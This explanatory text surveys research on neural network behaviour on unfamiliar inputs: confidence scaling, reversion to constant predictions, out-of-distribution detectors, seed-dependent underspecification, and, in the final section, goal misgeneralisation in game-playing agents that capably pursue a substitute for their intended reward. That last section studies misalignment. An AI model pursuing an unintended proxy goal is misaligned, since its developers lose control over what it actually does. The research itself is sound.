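As α grows, the gap between the score of the class with the highest rate s and the other scores grows without limit. If there are two classes and their scores differ by 0.5α, the leading class gets a probability of 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and over 99.99% at α = 20. Confidence rises like this in almost every direction, unless two classes have exactly the same rates throughout a region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

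Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues still tested the scaling on noise images. The median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a digit classifier and between 8.1 and 28.1 for three classifiers of photographs. When they clipped the scaled images back to valid pixel values, the classifiers still classified at least 98.7% of them with more than 95% confidence.

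### Predictions that move towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, reached a different conclusion by testing inputs that nobody had designed to fool a network. As inputs became less familiar, the predictions tended to become more alike and to approach one particular value, which they call the optimal constant solution. This is the best single answer for someone who never sees the input:

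optimal constant solution = the value of f that minimises (1/N) × [ loss(f, y₁) + … + loss(f, y_N) ]

The formula is the ordinary training loss with the input removed, so the same answer f, like the lender's 9%, must be used for all N training examples. For a standard classifier, the solution is the share of each class in the training data, or 10% each for ten equally common classes. For a model that predicts a number and minimises squared error, it is the average training label.

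The researchers trained models on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested them on less familiar material. They tested ImageNet classifiers on sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects, and tested classifiers trained on product photographs on clip art. Other tests used noisy photographs, blurred faces, skin images from patients in other countries, and reviews by Amazon customers who were not in the training data.

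The researchers measured unfamiliarity by training a simple second model to tell the training data from the test data. The score was the average probability this model gave to test inputs being test data. A score of 0.5 means that it could not tell the two apart, and a score of 1 means that it always could. The researchers also measured the distance between the main model's predictions and the optimal constant solution. This distance generally shrank as the score rose, across three loss functions and two families of network.

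Kang and colleagues tested models that predict a number together with its uncertainty. On unfamiliar inputs, the predicted uncertainty rose towards the spread of all the training labels. This ruled out the possibility that unfamiliar inputs merely produce small outputs, which softmax turns into an even split.

Their measures have weaknesses, some of which they point out. A test set with only one kind of familiar image would get a high unfamiliarity score, although the model might handle it well. The text result is less convincing than the others because they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice alone could have moved the predictions towards the constant.

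### Weak signals and fixed biases

Each layer of a network multiplies the signal from the previous layer by its weights and adds bias terms, which are numbers that do not depend on the input:

next signal = σ(W × signal + b)

Here W stands for the weights, b for the biases and σ for a simple function such as ReLU. Training adjusts W to respond to patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar image produces patterns that match W less well, so W × signal is smaller. The next layer receives a weaker signal and weakens it further. By the last layers, the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every image.

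Suppose a classifier has learned from photographs of which 90% show dogs and 10% show cats. Its dog score minus its cat score equals the signal from the image plus a bias of 2.2, which on its own gives a 90% probability of "dog". A familiar cat produces a signal of −6, so the probability of "dog" falls to 2%. A fox produces a signal of only −0.6, so the classifier still gives "dog" a probability of 83%, mostly because of the bias. The constant solution is confident here because dogs were so common in training. Reverting to it is cautious only when the training labels are well mixed.

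Kang and colleagues tested the steps of this mechanism in classifiers of digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signals in the later layers shrank, and a smaller share of each signal lay in the directions the weights respond to most. When they set the signal near the end of the network to zero, leaving only the biases, the output closely matched the optimal constant solution. Signals also weakened in a larger ImageNet network, and in networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size.

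They also proved, for simplified deep networks with two classes, that only a narrow set of signals can reach the output. The proof leaves part of the question open because the final bias in these networks depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. The bias therefore matches the constant solution only if those examples have the same mix of classes as the rest.

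### Choosing the default through the scoring rule

If unfamiliar inputs lead to the optimal constant solution, developers can choose a loss whose constant solution is a safe action. Kang and colleagues gave a classifier the option to abstain, with 1 point for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The model learned to predict the reward for every option and then took the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns on average

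0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points.

Abstaining earns 0, which is more than guessing earns on average for someone who never sees the picture. A model whose predictions move towards these averages as pictures become stranger will therefore abstain more often, without any training on strange pictures. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images cannot abstain, so it keeps choosing a label by default.

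The penalty for wrong answers needed to make abstention the default depends on the mix of classes. With ten equally common classes, any penalty above 1/9 of a point is enough. With nine dogs to every cat, a 4-point penalty still leaves "dog" as the default, because a blind guess of "dog" earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5 points. The developers would have to raise the penalty above 9 points, and the model should then abstain on familiar pictures too unless it is at least 90% sure.

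In tests on four image datasets, the reward-predicting models abstained more as the images became less familiar, and their advantage over ordinary classifiers grew. That comparison favors them because the ordinary classifiers could not abstain. The researchers also compared them with a classifier that abstained when its confidence fell below a threshold calibrated on the unfamiliar images themselves. This classifier represents the best achievable result, and the reward-predicting models came fairly close to it. Kang later led the study that found a similar default in fine-tuned language models.

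### Inputs that produce strong signals

The researchers found two exceptions. The first came when they altered digits slightly in the direction that most increased the classifier's error, a standard way to make adversarial inputs. The predictions moved away from the constant solution, and the signals inside the network were stronger than for normal digits. The second was a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, but speckled noise moved them away from it, towards older ages. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

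In both cases the input was unfamiliar as a whole but contained something the weights respond to strongly. The same explanation fits the evolved baseball with its red stitching. A developer can therefore expect the default when a picture shares little with the training data, but not when it shares a few telling features, whether by accident or because an attacker added them.

The two theorems are compatible because Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues assume inputs of limited size. Hein and colleagues' measurements support both views. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 99% on digits, 82% on letters, 65% on pictures of clothing, 49% on grey photographs and 46% on noise. Confidence fell as the images became less like digits, but even on noise it was far above the 10% that the constant solution would give.

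The table gives the same measurement for a classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. It also shows two remedies that Hein and colleagues tried. The first added noise images to the training data and rewarded the classifier for dividing its confidence evenly among the classes on those images. The second did the same after altering each noise image to raise the classifier's confidence.

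| Images | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the ten classes | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Objects from other classes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Training with altered noise made the classifier split its confidence evenly across the classes when shown noise, without making it less accurate on familiar photographs. It had no effect on how the classifier responded to other objects and classrooms, the kind of unfamiliar picture a camera is likely to take. Scaling up the input could still push the classifier to 99.9% confidence, though the median factor required rose from 8.1 to 45.3. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative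 Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network, which provably outweighs the original classes on inputs far from the data.

### What later work adds

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, accept both findings and assign them to different kinds of network. They trained a small ReLU network to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. Beyond 3 the network continues in a straight line, at roughly 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it returns about 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing. A classifier's probabilities cannot grow without limit, because softmax keeps them between 0 and 1. But Hein and colleagues proved that these probabilities can go to 100% instead of to the training mix, so a limited output is not necessarily a cautious one. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) shows that a single normalisation layer limits the outputs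 of very wide networks far from the data, but those outputs are not necessarily cautious either.

Rocha and colleagues add that returning the constant may be the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling value than an absurd one. If an age estimator returns 34 for a blurred face, nobody can tell from the number alone that it is the average age in the training data.

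The results of two other studies fit the weak-signal explanation, but neither study tested it directly. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 did worse the further its inputs lay from the training data, which the paper attributes to "weak or ambiguous corrections" from the training examples. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) tested two ImageNet classifiers on microscope images and pictures of rangoli, a South Asian floor decoration, neither of which is an ImageNet class. The classifiers scattered these images over many unrelated labels, and their internal patterns varied much more from picture to picture than they did for cats, dogs or cars. If the probabilities are nearly even, small differences decide which label comes first, so scattered labels are compatible with the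 classifiers falling back on a regular default. None of these studies repeats Kang and colleagues' measurements.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs unlike the training data so that a person or another system can handle them. Most detectors are small programs that compute a score from an existing classifier and flag the input when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest detector uses the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. Others measure how far the network's internal signals for the input are from those for the training images.

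Even when a classifier is less confident on unfamiliar images on average, individual ones can be hard to detect. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was on average 15 percentage points less confident on house numbers than on familiar photographs. But a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores will not solve this. A classifier's confidence measures how strongly it favours one of its classes over the others, not whether the picture belongs to any of them. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from vehicles does not require any feature that separates cats from dogs, so the internal signals for the two animals overlapped almost entirely.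 A detector based on those signals ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the mechanism Kang and colleagues describe, the classifier would not fall back on its default, because a dog produces a strong "cat" signal.

Familiar inputs can also produce low confidence. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is right to have low confidence in any single label. Confidence-based detectors could barely separate these photographs from unfamiliar ones (about 60% on the same scale).

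Across 14 ImageNet models, confidence-based detectors missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when they accepted 95% of the familiar ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming images are unfamiliar and the detector misses 60 of them. It flags the other 40 but also flags 495 familiar images, so only about one in thirteen flagged images is unfamiliar.

Li and colleagues tested the usual remedies too:

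- Training a classifier to be unsure about a collection of outside images improved most detection results, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of the familiar classes, such as noisy ones.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for things similar to its examples. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but not hamsters and mice.
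- Estimating the model's uncertainty about its own weights became less useful with more training data, because that uncertainty shrinks even though unfamiliar objects still exist.
- Larger models helped slowly. Even with the largest, trained on internet-scale data, a detector that had seen labelled examples of both kinds of image scored more than 5 percentage points below perfect separation.

Their criticism is strongest for new objects that resemble the old ones. Detectors are still useful, since many score around 90% on standard tests with a mix of unfamiliar images. But the criticism means that developers have to decide what should happen when an image is unfamiliar. A hospital that buys a new scanner may want its classifier to keep diagnosing correctly even though the images look different, and a detector that flags every new image would defeat that purpose.

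### Detector rankings that change with training

A developer who wants a detector would naturally pick the one that ranks highest on a benchmark. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested whether a detector's rank depends on the classifier it is used with. They paired each of 21 detectors with each of 56 classifiers and tested every pair on eight sets of unfamiliar images. The classifiers had the same design (ResNet-50) and the same ImageNet training data, but different training methods.

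The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation in the results. The pairing of classifier and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either alone. SCALE, the best detector overall, had an average rank of 5.15 out of 21, so it was typically not the best choice for a given classifier. It relies on the strength of certain internal signals, which newer training methods change. GRAM, a detector from 2020 that uses statistics from many layers, had an average rank of 6.54 but varied less.

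Detection of unfamiliar images improved as classifier accuracy rose to 76.2%, the level of the original training method, and then declined slightly as accuracy rose further. Methods that raise accuracy beyond that level, such as blending pairs of training images, also tend to make the signals for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Krumpl and colleagues therefore recommend using detectors based on distances or statistics for classifiers with heavily modified training, or testing each combination of classifier and detector separately.

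Their results also support Li and colleagues' point about confidence. The simplest detector scored 90.7% at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier had labelled correctly, but only 67.7% at separating them from familiar ones it had mislabelled. This suggests that the detector partly responds to the classifier's mistakes rather than to unfamiliarity. GRAM scored 89.7% in both cases.

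Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best detectors also differ between two common designs of image network, and in one of them between slightly and very unfamiliar images. The rankings were related to the geometry of the classifier's internal signals, such as how tightly the signals for each class cluster together (correlations of 0.37 to 0.70), which developers can measure on the training data alone. The researchers used such measurements to predict a shortlist of detectors for classifiers of a design that the predictor had not seen. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best possible detector was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap when the strongest single detector was applied everywhere. This comparison favours the shortlist, because a developer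 without unfamiliar images to test on would not know which detector on it is best.

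## Identically trained models that behave differently in use

The classifiers that Krumpl and colleagues compared had the same design and training data but different training methods. Models can also behave differently when the training method is the same. Training programs use random numbers to set a network's starting weights and to shuffle the examples, and a number called the random seed determines both. Runs with different seeds produce different weights. Developers usually treat the resulting models as interchangeable if they score about equally on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training.

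D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that such models can behave very differently on other inputs. The researchers, most of them at Google, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with nearly equal error on held-out data:

F* = all models f that the procedure could return with error(f) close to the lowest achievable error

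Training returns one member of F*, and developers can't tell from the held-out score which one they have. Which one they get depends on details, such as the random seed, that nobody chooses for their effect on the model's behaviour.

### Two features that always agree

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. It receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and predicts

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A linear model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example, x₁ equals x₂ and the correct answer equals both, so the answer for (3, 3) is 3. Any weights that sum to 1 fit this data perfectly, including (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (5, −4). They also get a perfect score on held-out data, because x₁ equals x₂ there too. But for the input (1, 0) the output is w₁, so these three models return 0.5, 1 and 5.

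The starting weights determine which model the developers get. The usual training procedure changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. Since the two inputs are always equal in training, both weights change by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them stays the same. A run that starts at (0.9, 0.3) ends at (0.8, 0.2), and one that starts at (0.1, 0.5) ends at (0.3, 0.7). For the input (1, 0), the first model returns 0.8 and the second returns 0.3. Training on more examples with equal inputs, even a million, would not change this, but one example with unequal inputs would be enough. If the correct answer for (1, 0) is 1, for instance, only the weights (1, 0) fit all the examples.

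Genetics has a real version of this example. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so it is hard to tell from the data which variant in a cluster affects a trait. Researchers who build a genetic risk score often keep only one variant from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, changing only which variant they kept from each cluster. The scores performed about equally well on British people like those in the training data. Their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and a score's rank in the British group barely predicted its rank in the other group (the correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

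Early forecasts of an epidemic have the same problem. In a standard model, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this rate. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2, or about 22% a day. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, it is also 0.2. But the share of the population infected at the peak is

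peak share = 1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD),

which gives 30% for the first pair of values and 4.5% for the second. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the value of D at which the fitting program started determined which forecast it returned.

### A defect that every training run shares

A model can also fail because its training data supports a wrong conclusion, and retraining with another seed doesn't fix that. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One system learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that their death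 rate was below average. The models needed outcomes for asthma patients who went home untreated, but the records didn't contain them.

Different kinds of model learned from these records to treat asthma as protective. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the patient's features, gave asthma a negative weight. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible model on 9,847 of the patients, and it also treated asthma as protective. They consider it certain that the original project's neural networks had learned this pattern too.

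Those networks were the most accurate models in the project. Their AUC on one dataset, the chance of rating a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, was 86%, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers still decided against using them on patients because, although they knew how to correct the asthma error, they couldn't inspect the networks for similar errors, such as predicting that pregnancy lowers the risk. In a logistic regression, someone can see the weight for asthma and change it. The 2015 model has a separate graph for each feature, so a doctor can redraw the one for asthma or remove it.

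The graphs showed other patterns of this kind. Hospital staff had recorded a blood test as 0 if nobody had done it, and the model gave these patients a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. As with the lender's blank employment box, a missing value is useful only while values go missing for the same reasons as in the training data.

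D'Amour and colleagues call failures like the asthma rule structural. Developers can distinguish them from underspecification by training the model several times. If every resulting model makes the same error, the data or the design is probably the source. If only some do, the data and design allow a model without the error, and the developers got one with it by chance.

### Fifty runs of one image classifier

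D'Amour and colleagues used this method on several systems. They trained each system repeatedly, changing only the seed or a similar detail, and checked that the resulting models scored about equally on held-out data. They then ran stress tests on the models, using inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that ordinary held-out data doesn't cover.

The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger classifier that had already learned from 300 million photographs, on ImageNet 30 times. Each BiT run started from the same pretrained weights, but they changed the seed and the way the program drew the starting values of the new weights. The stress tests used artificially damaged ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy over all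 runs, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50, average and standard deviation | BiT, average and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9%, 0.1 | 86.2%, 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7%, 2.4 | 55.5%, 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1%, 0.8 | 46.2%, 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0%, 0.7 | 51.5%, 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7%, 0.3 | 72.3%, 0.2 |
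| ObjectNet | 25.9%, 0.2 | 52.0%, 0.5 |

The evidence for underspecification is the standard deviation across runs, not the drop in average accuracy. Average accuracy can drop because pixelation destroys detail that any classifier would need, or because all the runs share a defect. Neither explains why some runs do better than others, since all of them had the same design, training data and test images. ResNet-50's average accuracy dropped by similar amounts, to 19.7% on pixelated photographs and 25.9% on ObjectNet. But nearly every run scored close to the average on ObjectNet, while a typical run was 2.4 points away from it on pixelated photographs. The same training procedure could therefore have given the developers a noticeably better or worse classifier of pixelated images.

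The researchers found no clear correlation between a run's accuracy on ordinary photographs and its accuracy on the damaged ones, so the first did not help them identify the better runs.

Runs with similar accuracy can also make different mistakes. On average, two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 51% of ObjectNet photographs and 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because the models make more errors on ObjectNet and so have more ways to disagree.

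### Eye and skin images

The medical results are similar but less conclusive. The team trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. The versions' AUC varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera's test set was small (287 images against 3,712), which makes scores noisier, but the difference remained significant after the researchers allowed for this (p = 0.007). They also compared two of the versions closely. The two models' predicted risks matched the true rates of disease about equally well on images from the familiar cameras, but one model's matched better than the other's on images from the new camera.

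Ten versions of a model for skin conditions had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy varied more within some skin types. The researchers tested whether chance could explain the variation in four skin types. It could for three, but it was an unlikely explanation for the fourth, which had 798 images (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence that the versions differ by more than chance, because chance alone would produce at least one result that strong in about 11% of sets of four tests.

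### Gender associations and the time of day

Changing the seed changed how much language models relied on stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a Google language model with 340 million weights, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each task. The 100 versions fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences were all agreed well with human ratings, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90.

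The stress test compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man and about a woman. For each profession, the researchers calculated how much closer the model placed it to "woman" than to "man". They correlated these differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model that ignored gender would have a correlation near zero. The correlations for the 100 versions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

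In another task, the models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy varied only between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier study found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. More accurate versions were not clearly more or less stereotyped, which suggests the models didn't need strong gender associations to do the task well.

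The data does determine some associations. The team also trained 20 copies of word2vec, an older program that represents words as lists of numbers, and every copy had strong gender associations. On three tests of racial associations, however, statistical significance often depended on the random seed.

The health-records experiment tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury, which doctors diagnose from the level of creatinine in the blood, up to 48 hours ahead. Most hospital patients have a routine creatinine test in the morning, while later tests are more often for patients who need close monitoring. Kidney injury was therefore more common among patients tested after noon (about 9%) than among those tested earlier (5% to 6%), although among all patients its rate was about the same throughout the day. A model can use the time of a test as a clue, but that clue may be unreliable in a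 hospital with a different routine.

The researchers trained 15 versions of the model on records from US veterans' hospitals, using five seeds for each of three types of network. They then shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to kidney injury. Before these changes, the best and worst versions differed by 1.1 to 1.2 points at each time of day, on a measure with a maximum of 100. Afterwards they differed by 1.6 to 2.0 points. The increase is small, and part of the gap comes from the type of network. But of two versions that differed only in their seed, one was far more sensitive to the altered records, and most of the decisions that changed did so in only one of the two versions.

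### What passing a test guarantees

A held-out test gives developers good control over average accuracy on familiar data, but not over other behaviour. The 50 ResNet-50 runs differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so a developer can predict that score before training starts. But if a hospital approves a retinal model and the developer later retrains it with some new images, the new version may have the same score and handle an unfamiliar camera differently. Recording the seed does not prevent this, because training with the same seed can produce a different model after even a small change to the data.

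Keeping the approved weights preserves the behaviour, but it prevents developers from correcting faults by retraining. Retraining to fix one fault may also change other behaviour that nobody thought to check. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend treating a stress-test result as a fact about one trained model, not about the method used to train it. If a company publishes results for one version and releases another, it has not tested the released version.

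The choice of model can also decide what happens to a particular person. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) notes that two models with nearly the lowest possible error can still disagree sharply on individual cases. If two lending models are each wrong about 10% of the same 10,000 applicants, they may be wrong about different people, so up to 2,000 applicants could get a loan from one model and a refusal from the other. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes training many comparably good models, with different seeds, settings and samples of the data, and measuring how much their predictions conflict. A lender could then have a person review the applications on which the models disagree.

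### Stress tests, ensembles and constraints

Stress tests can reveal differences between models, but only if somebody knows what to test. In the two-weight example, any input where x₁ and x₂ differ will reveal the difference. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) derives the smallest stress test that can distinguish between two models that agree on the observed data. Real training data may contain thousands of features that happen to occur together, and developers may have noticed only a few of them.

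A model's score on one stress test is also a poor predictor of its score on another. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned their BERT models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all 100 versions scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main standard test. Their scores varied much more on stress tests with spelling errors, negations or misleading overlaps between the sentences. A version that did well on one of these tests was often no better than average on the others, so developers have to test each behaviour that matters to them.

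Another remedy is to train several models, called an ensemble, and average their predictions. Averaging the two-weight models that return 0.8 and 0.3 for the input (1, 0) gives 0.55. If the correct answer is 1, the average is more accurate than 0.3 but less accurate than 0.8. D'Amour and colleagues found something similar with ResNet-50 models. Averaging more models improved accuracy on ordinary photographs and generally helped with the stress tests, but on pixelated photographs even the average of all 50 did not beat the best single model. That comparison somewhat favors the single model, because the researchers chose it by its score on the same pixelated photographs.

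Developers also treat disagreement within an ensemble as a warning, but this would miss a structural defect that all the models share. For example, a hundred pneumonia models could all predict that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Developers can also add a constraint that rules out the unwanted models. If they know that only x₁ matters, they can fix w₂ at zero without losing accuracy on the training data. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's input, and the model performed just as well on the standard test. They argue that when a problem is underspecified, adding such a constraint should typically leave test performance unchanged, because F* already contains models with the desired behaviour and equally good scores.

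Correcting a structural defect can make the test score worse. In the hospital records, including the held-out ones, asthma patients died less often. A model that treats asthma as dangerous would therefore predict deaths in those records less accurately, even though it would be safer for deciding whom to send home. A developer who accepts only changes that maintain the test score would reject the correction.

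### Speech recognition in 2026

More training data helps only if it distinguishes between the possible models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser built on a language model with 2 billion weights, using 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings and six seeds. All the runs started from identical weights, so the seed affected mainly the order of the training examples.

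The six runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by as much as 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The run with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice, so a developer who relied on the standard audiobook test would have picked the worst of the six models for the Common Voice speakers.

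The seed also affected how fairly the recogniser treated different groups. In a test set labelled by ethnicity, Black speakers had the highest error rate, which varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual margin of uncertainty, which researchers calculate from a single trained model, was only 1.76 points wide. A company could therefore report that a new method had reduced the gap between groups when the reduction came only from a change of seed.

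Increasing the training data from 100 to 460 hours of the same kind of clear recording made the differences between seeds about 37% larger on the researchers' main measure of fairness. Training on the recordings three times instead of once didn't reduce the differences either. Adding 500 hours of more varied and difficult speech did help. With 460 hours, the seed affected fairness more than a major design choice, how strongly the model compresses the sound, in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours, it did so in only 6. Ginjala and colleagues could not tell how much of this change came from variety and how much from volume. But the two-weight model is some evidence that variety matters, because only examples with unequal inputs changed its behaviour.

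### Where language models vary less

Some studies of language models have found less variation between runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 training runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size had similar accuracy on standard tests. Only two runs stood out, and in both the training loss had jumped suddenly, so their developers could have noticed the problem during training.

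The models agreed much less on individual answers. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic that allows for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ settled at about 0.5. For questions with four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Models can therefore disagree often even when accuracy is stable.

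In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of different runs, using models from the same collection. Late in training, runs of the larger models became more alike, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The runs converged most on frequent words. On rare words, they disagreed more at the end than before training, when all of them gave every token about the same probability. This resembles the problem with rare facts.

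Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and larger ones may be more stable. Two studies tested whether a short first stage of training on artificial data helps a language model. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), models with 154 million weights often gained from it in one run and lost in another, otherwise identical run. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), for each category of task, the effect on models with 3 billion weights had the same direction in all three seeds. The studies used different methods, so size may not be the only reason their results differed.

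Most developers only fine-tune an existing base model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases in models, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Fine-tuning the same base model with three random seeds changed the biases only moderately on average, though a few were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model may therefore have less influence over these biases than the company that trained the base.

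Fine-tuning can still leave important behaviour to chance in a large model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek, using three different random seeds. All three resulting models reasoned entirely in Greek, at about the same length. But they failed to give their answers in the requested form on 3% to 41% of questions, depending on the seed, and average accuracy was 76.2% with one seed and 68.7% with another. The seed made more difference than any change to the data or the training recipe that the researchers tried. In this case, developers could have identified the weaker run with an ordinary accuracy test.

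The opinions a model expresses can also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three language models on different mixtures of political views and measured how far their answers agreed with Democratic positions. The typical standard deviation across three seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and training method. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, generally made the results less dependent on the seed.

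## Models whose training examples left their goal or character open

D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers differed mainly in how many mistakes they made on unusual photographs. A model can also act competently in an unfamiliar situation but do something its developers did not intend, because its training examples fit more than one goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with simple video games.

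### A coin at the end of every level

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent is a neural network that receives the screen image and chooses the next move. It earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising them. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

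Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end therefore earned exactly the same reward, much as x₁ and x₂ always agreed in the two-weight model. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent earns little reward in a new situation because it capably pursues a different reward from the one used in training. "Goal" here means only the reward that best explains the agent's behaviour. The developers had specified the reward correctly, since only the coin earned points, but the training data included no levels in which running to the end was a mistake.

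This failure is easy to miss from the score alone. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, the agent didn't seek out the moved coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it. It still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent that ignores the coin can run into it on the way. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

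The agent could have learned to go to the end wall rather than to go right, since both goals fitted the training levels. Langosco and colleagues tested this with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it went through all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, a second component of the same system that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. One training run had thus produced two substitutes for the coin, going right in the agent's behaviour and reaching the wall in the critic's estimates.

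The agents behaved this way with several random seeds, so the outcome didn't depend on the seed, unlike the accuracy on pixelated photographs. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training favours a substitute goal that is simpler to learn than the real one or brings more frequent rewards. Their game of keys and chests illustrates the second case. The agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

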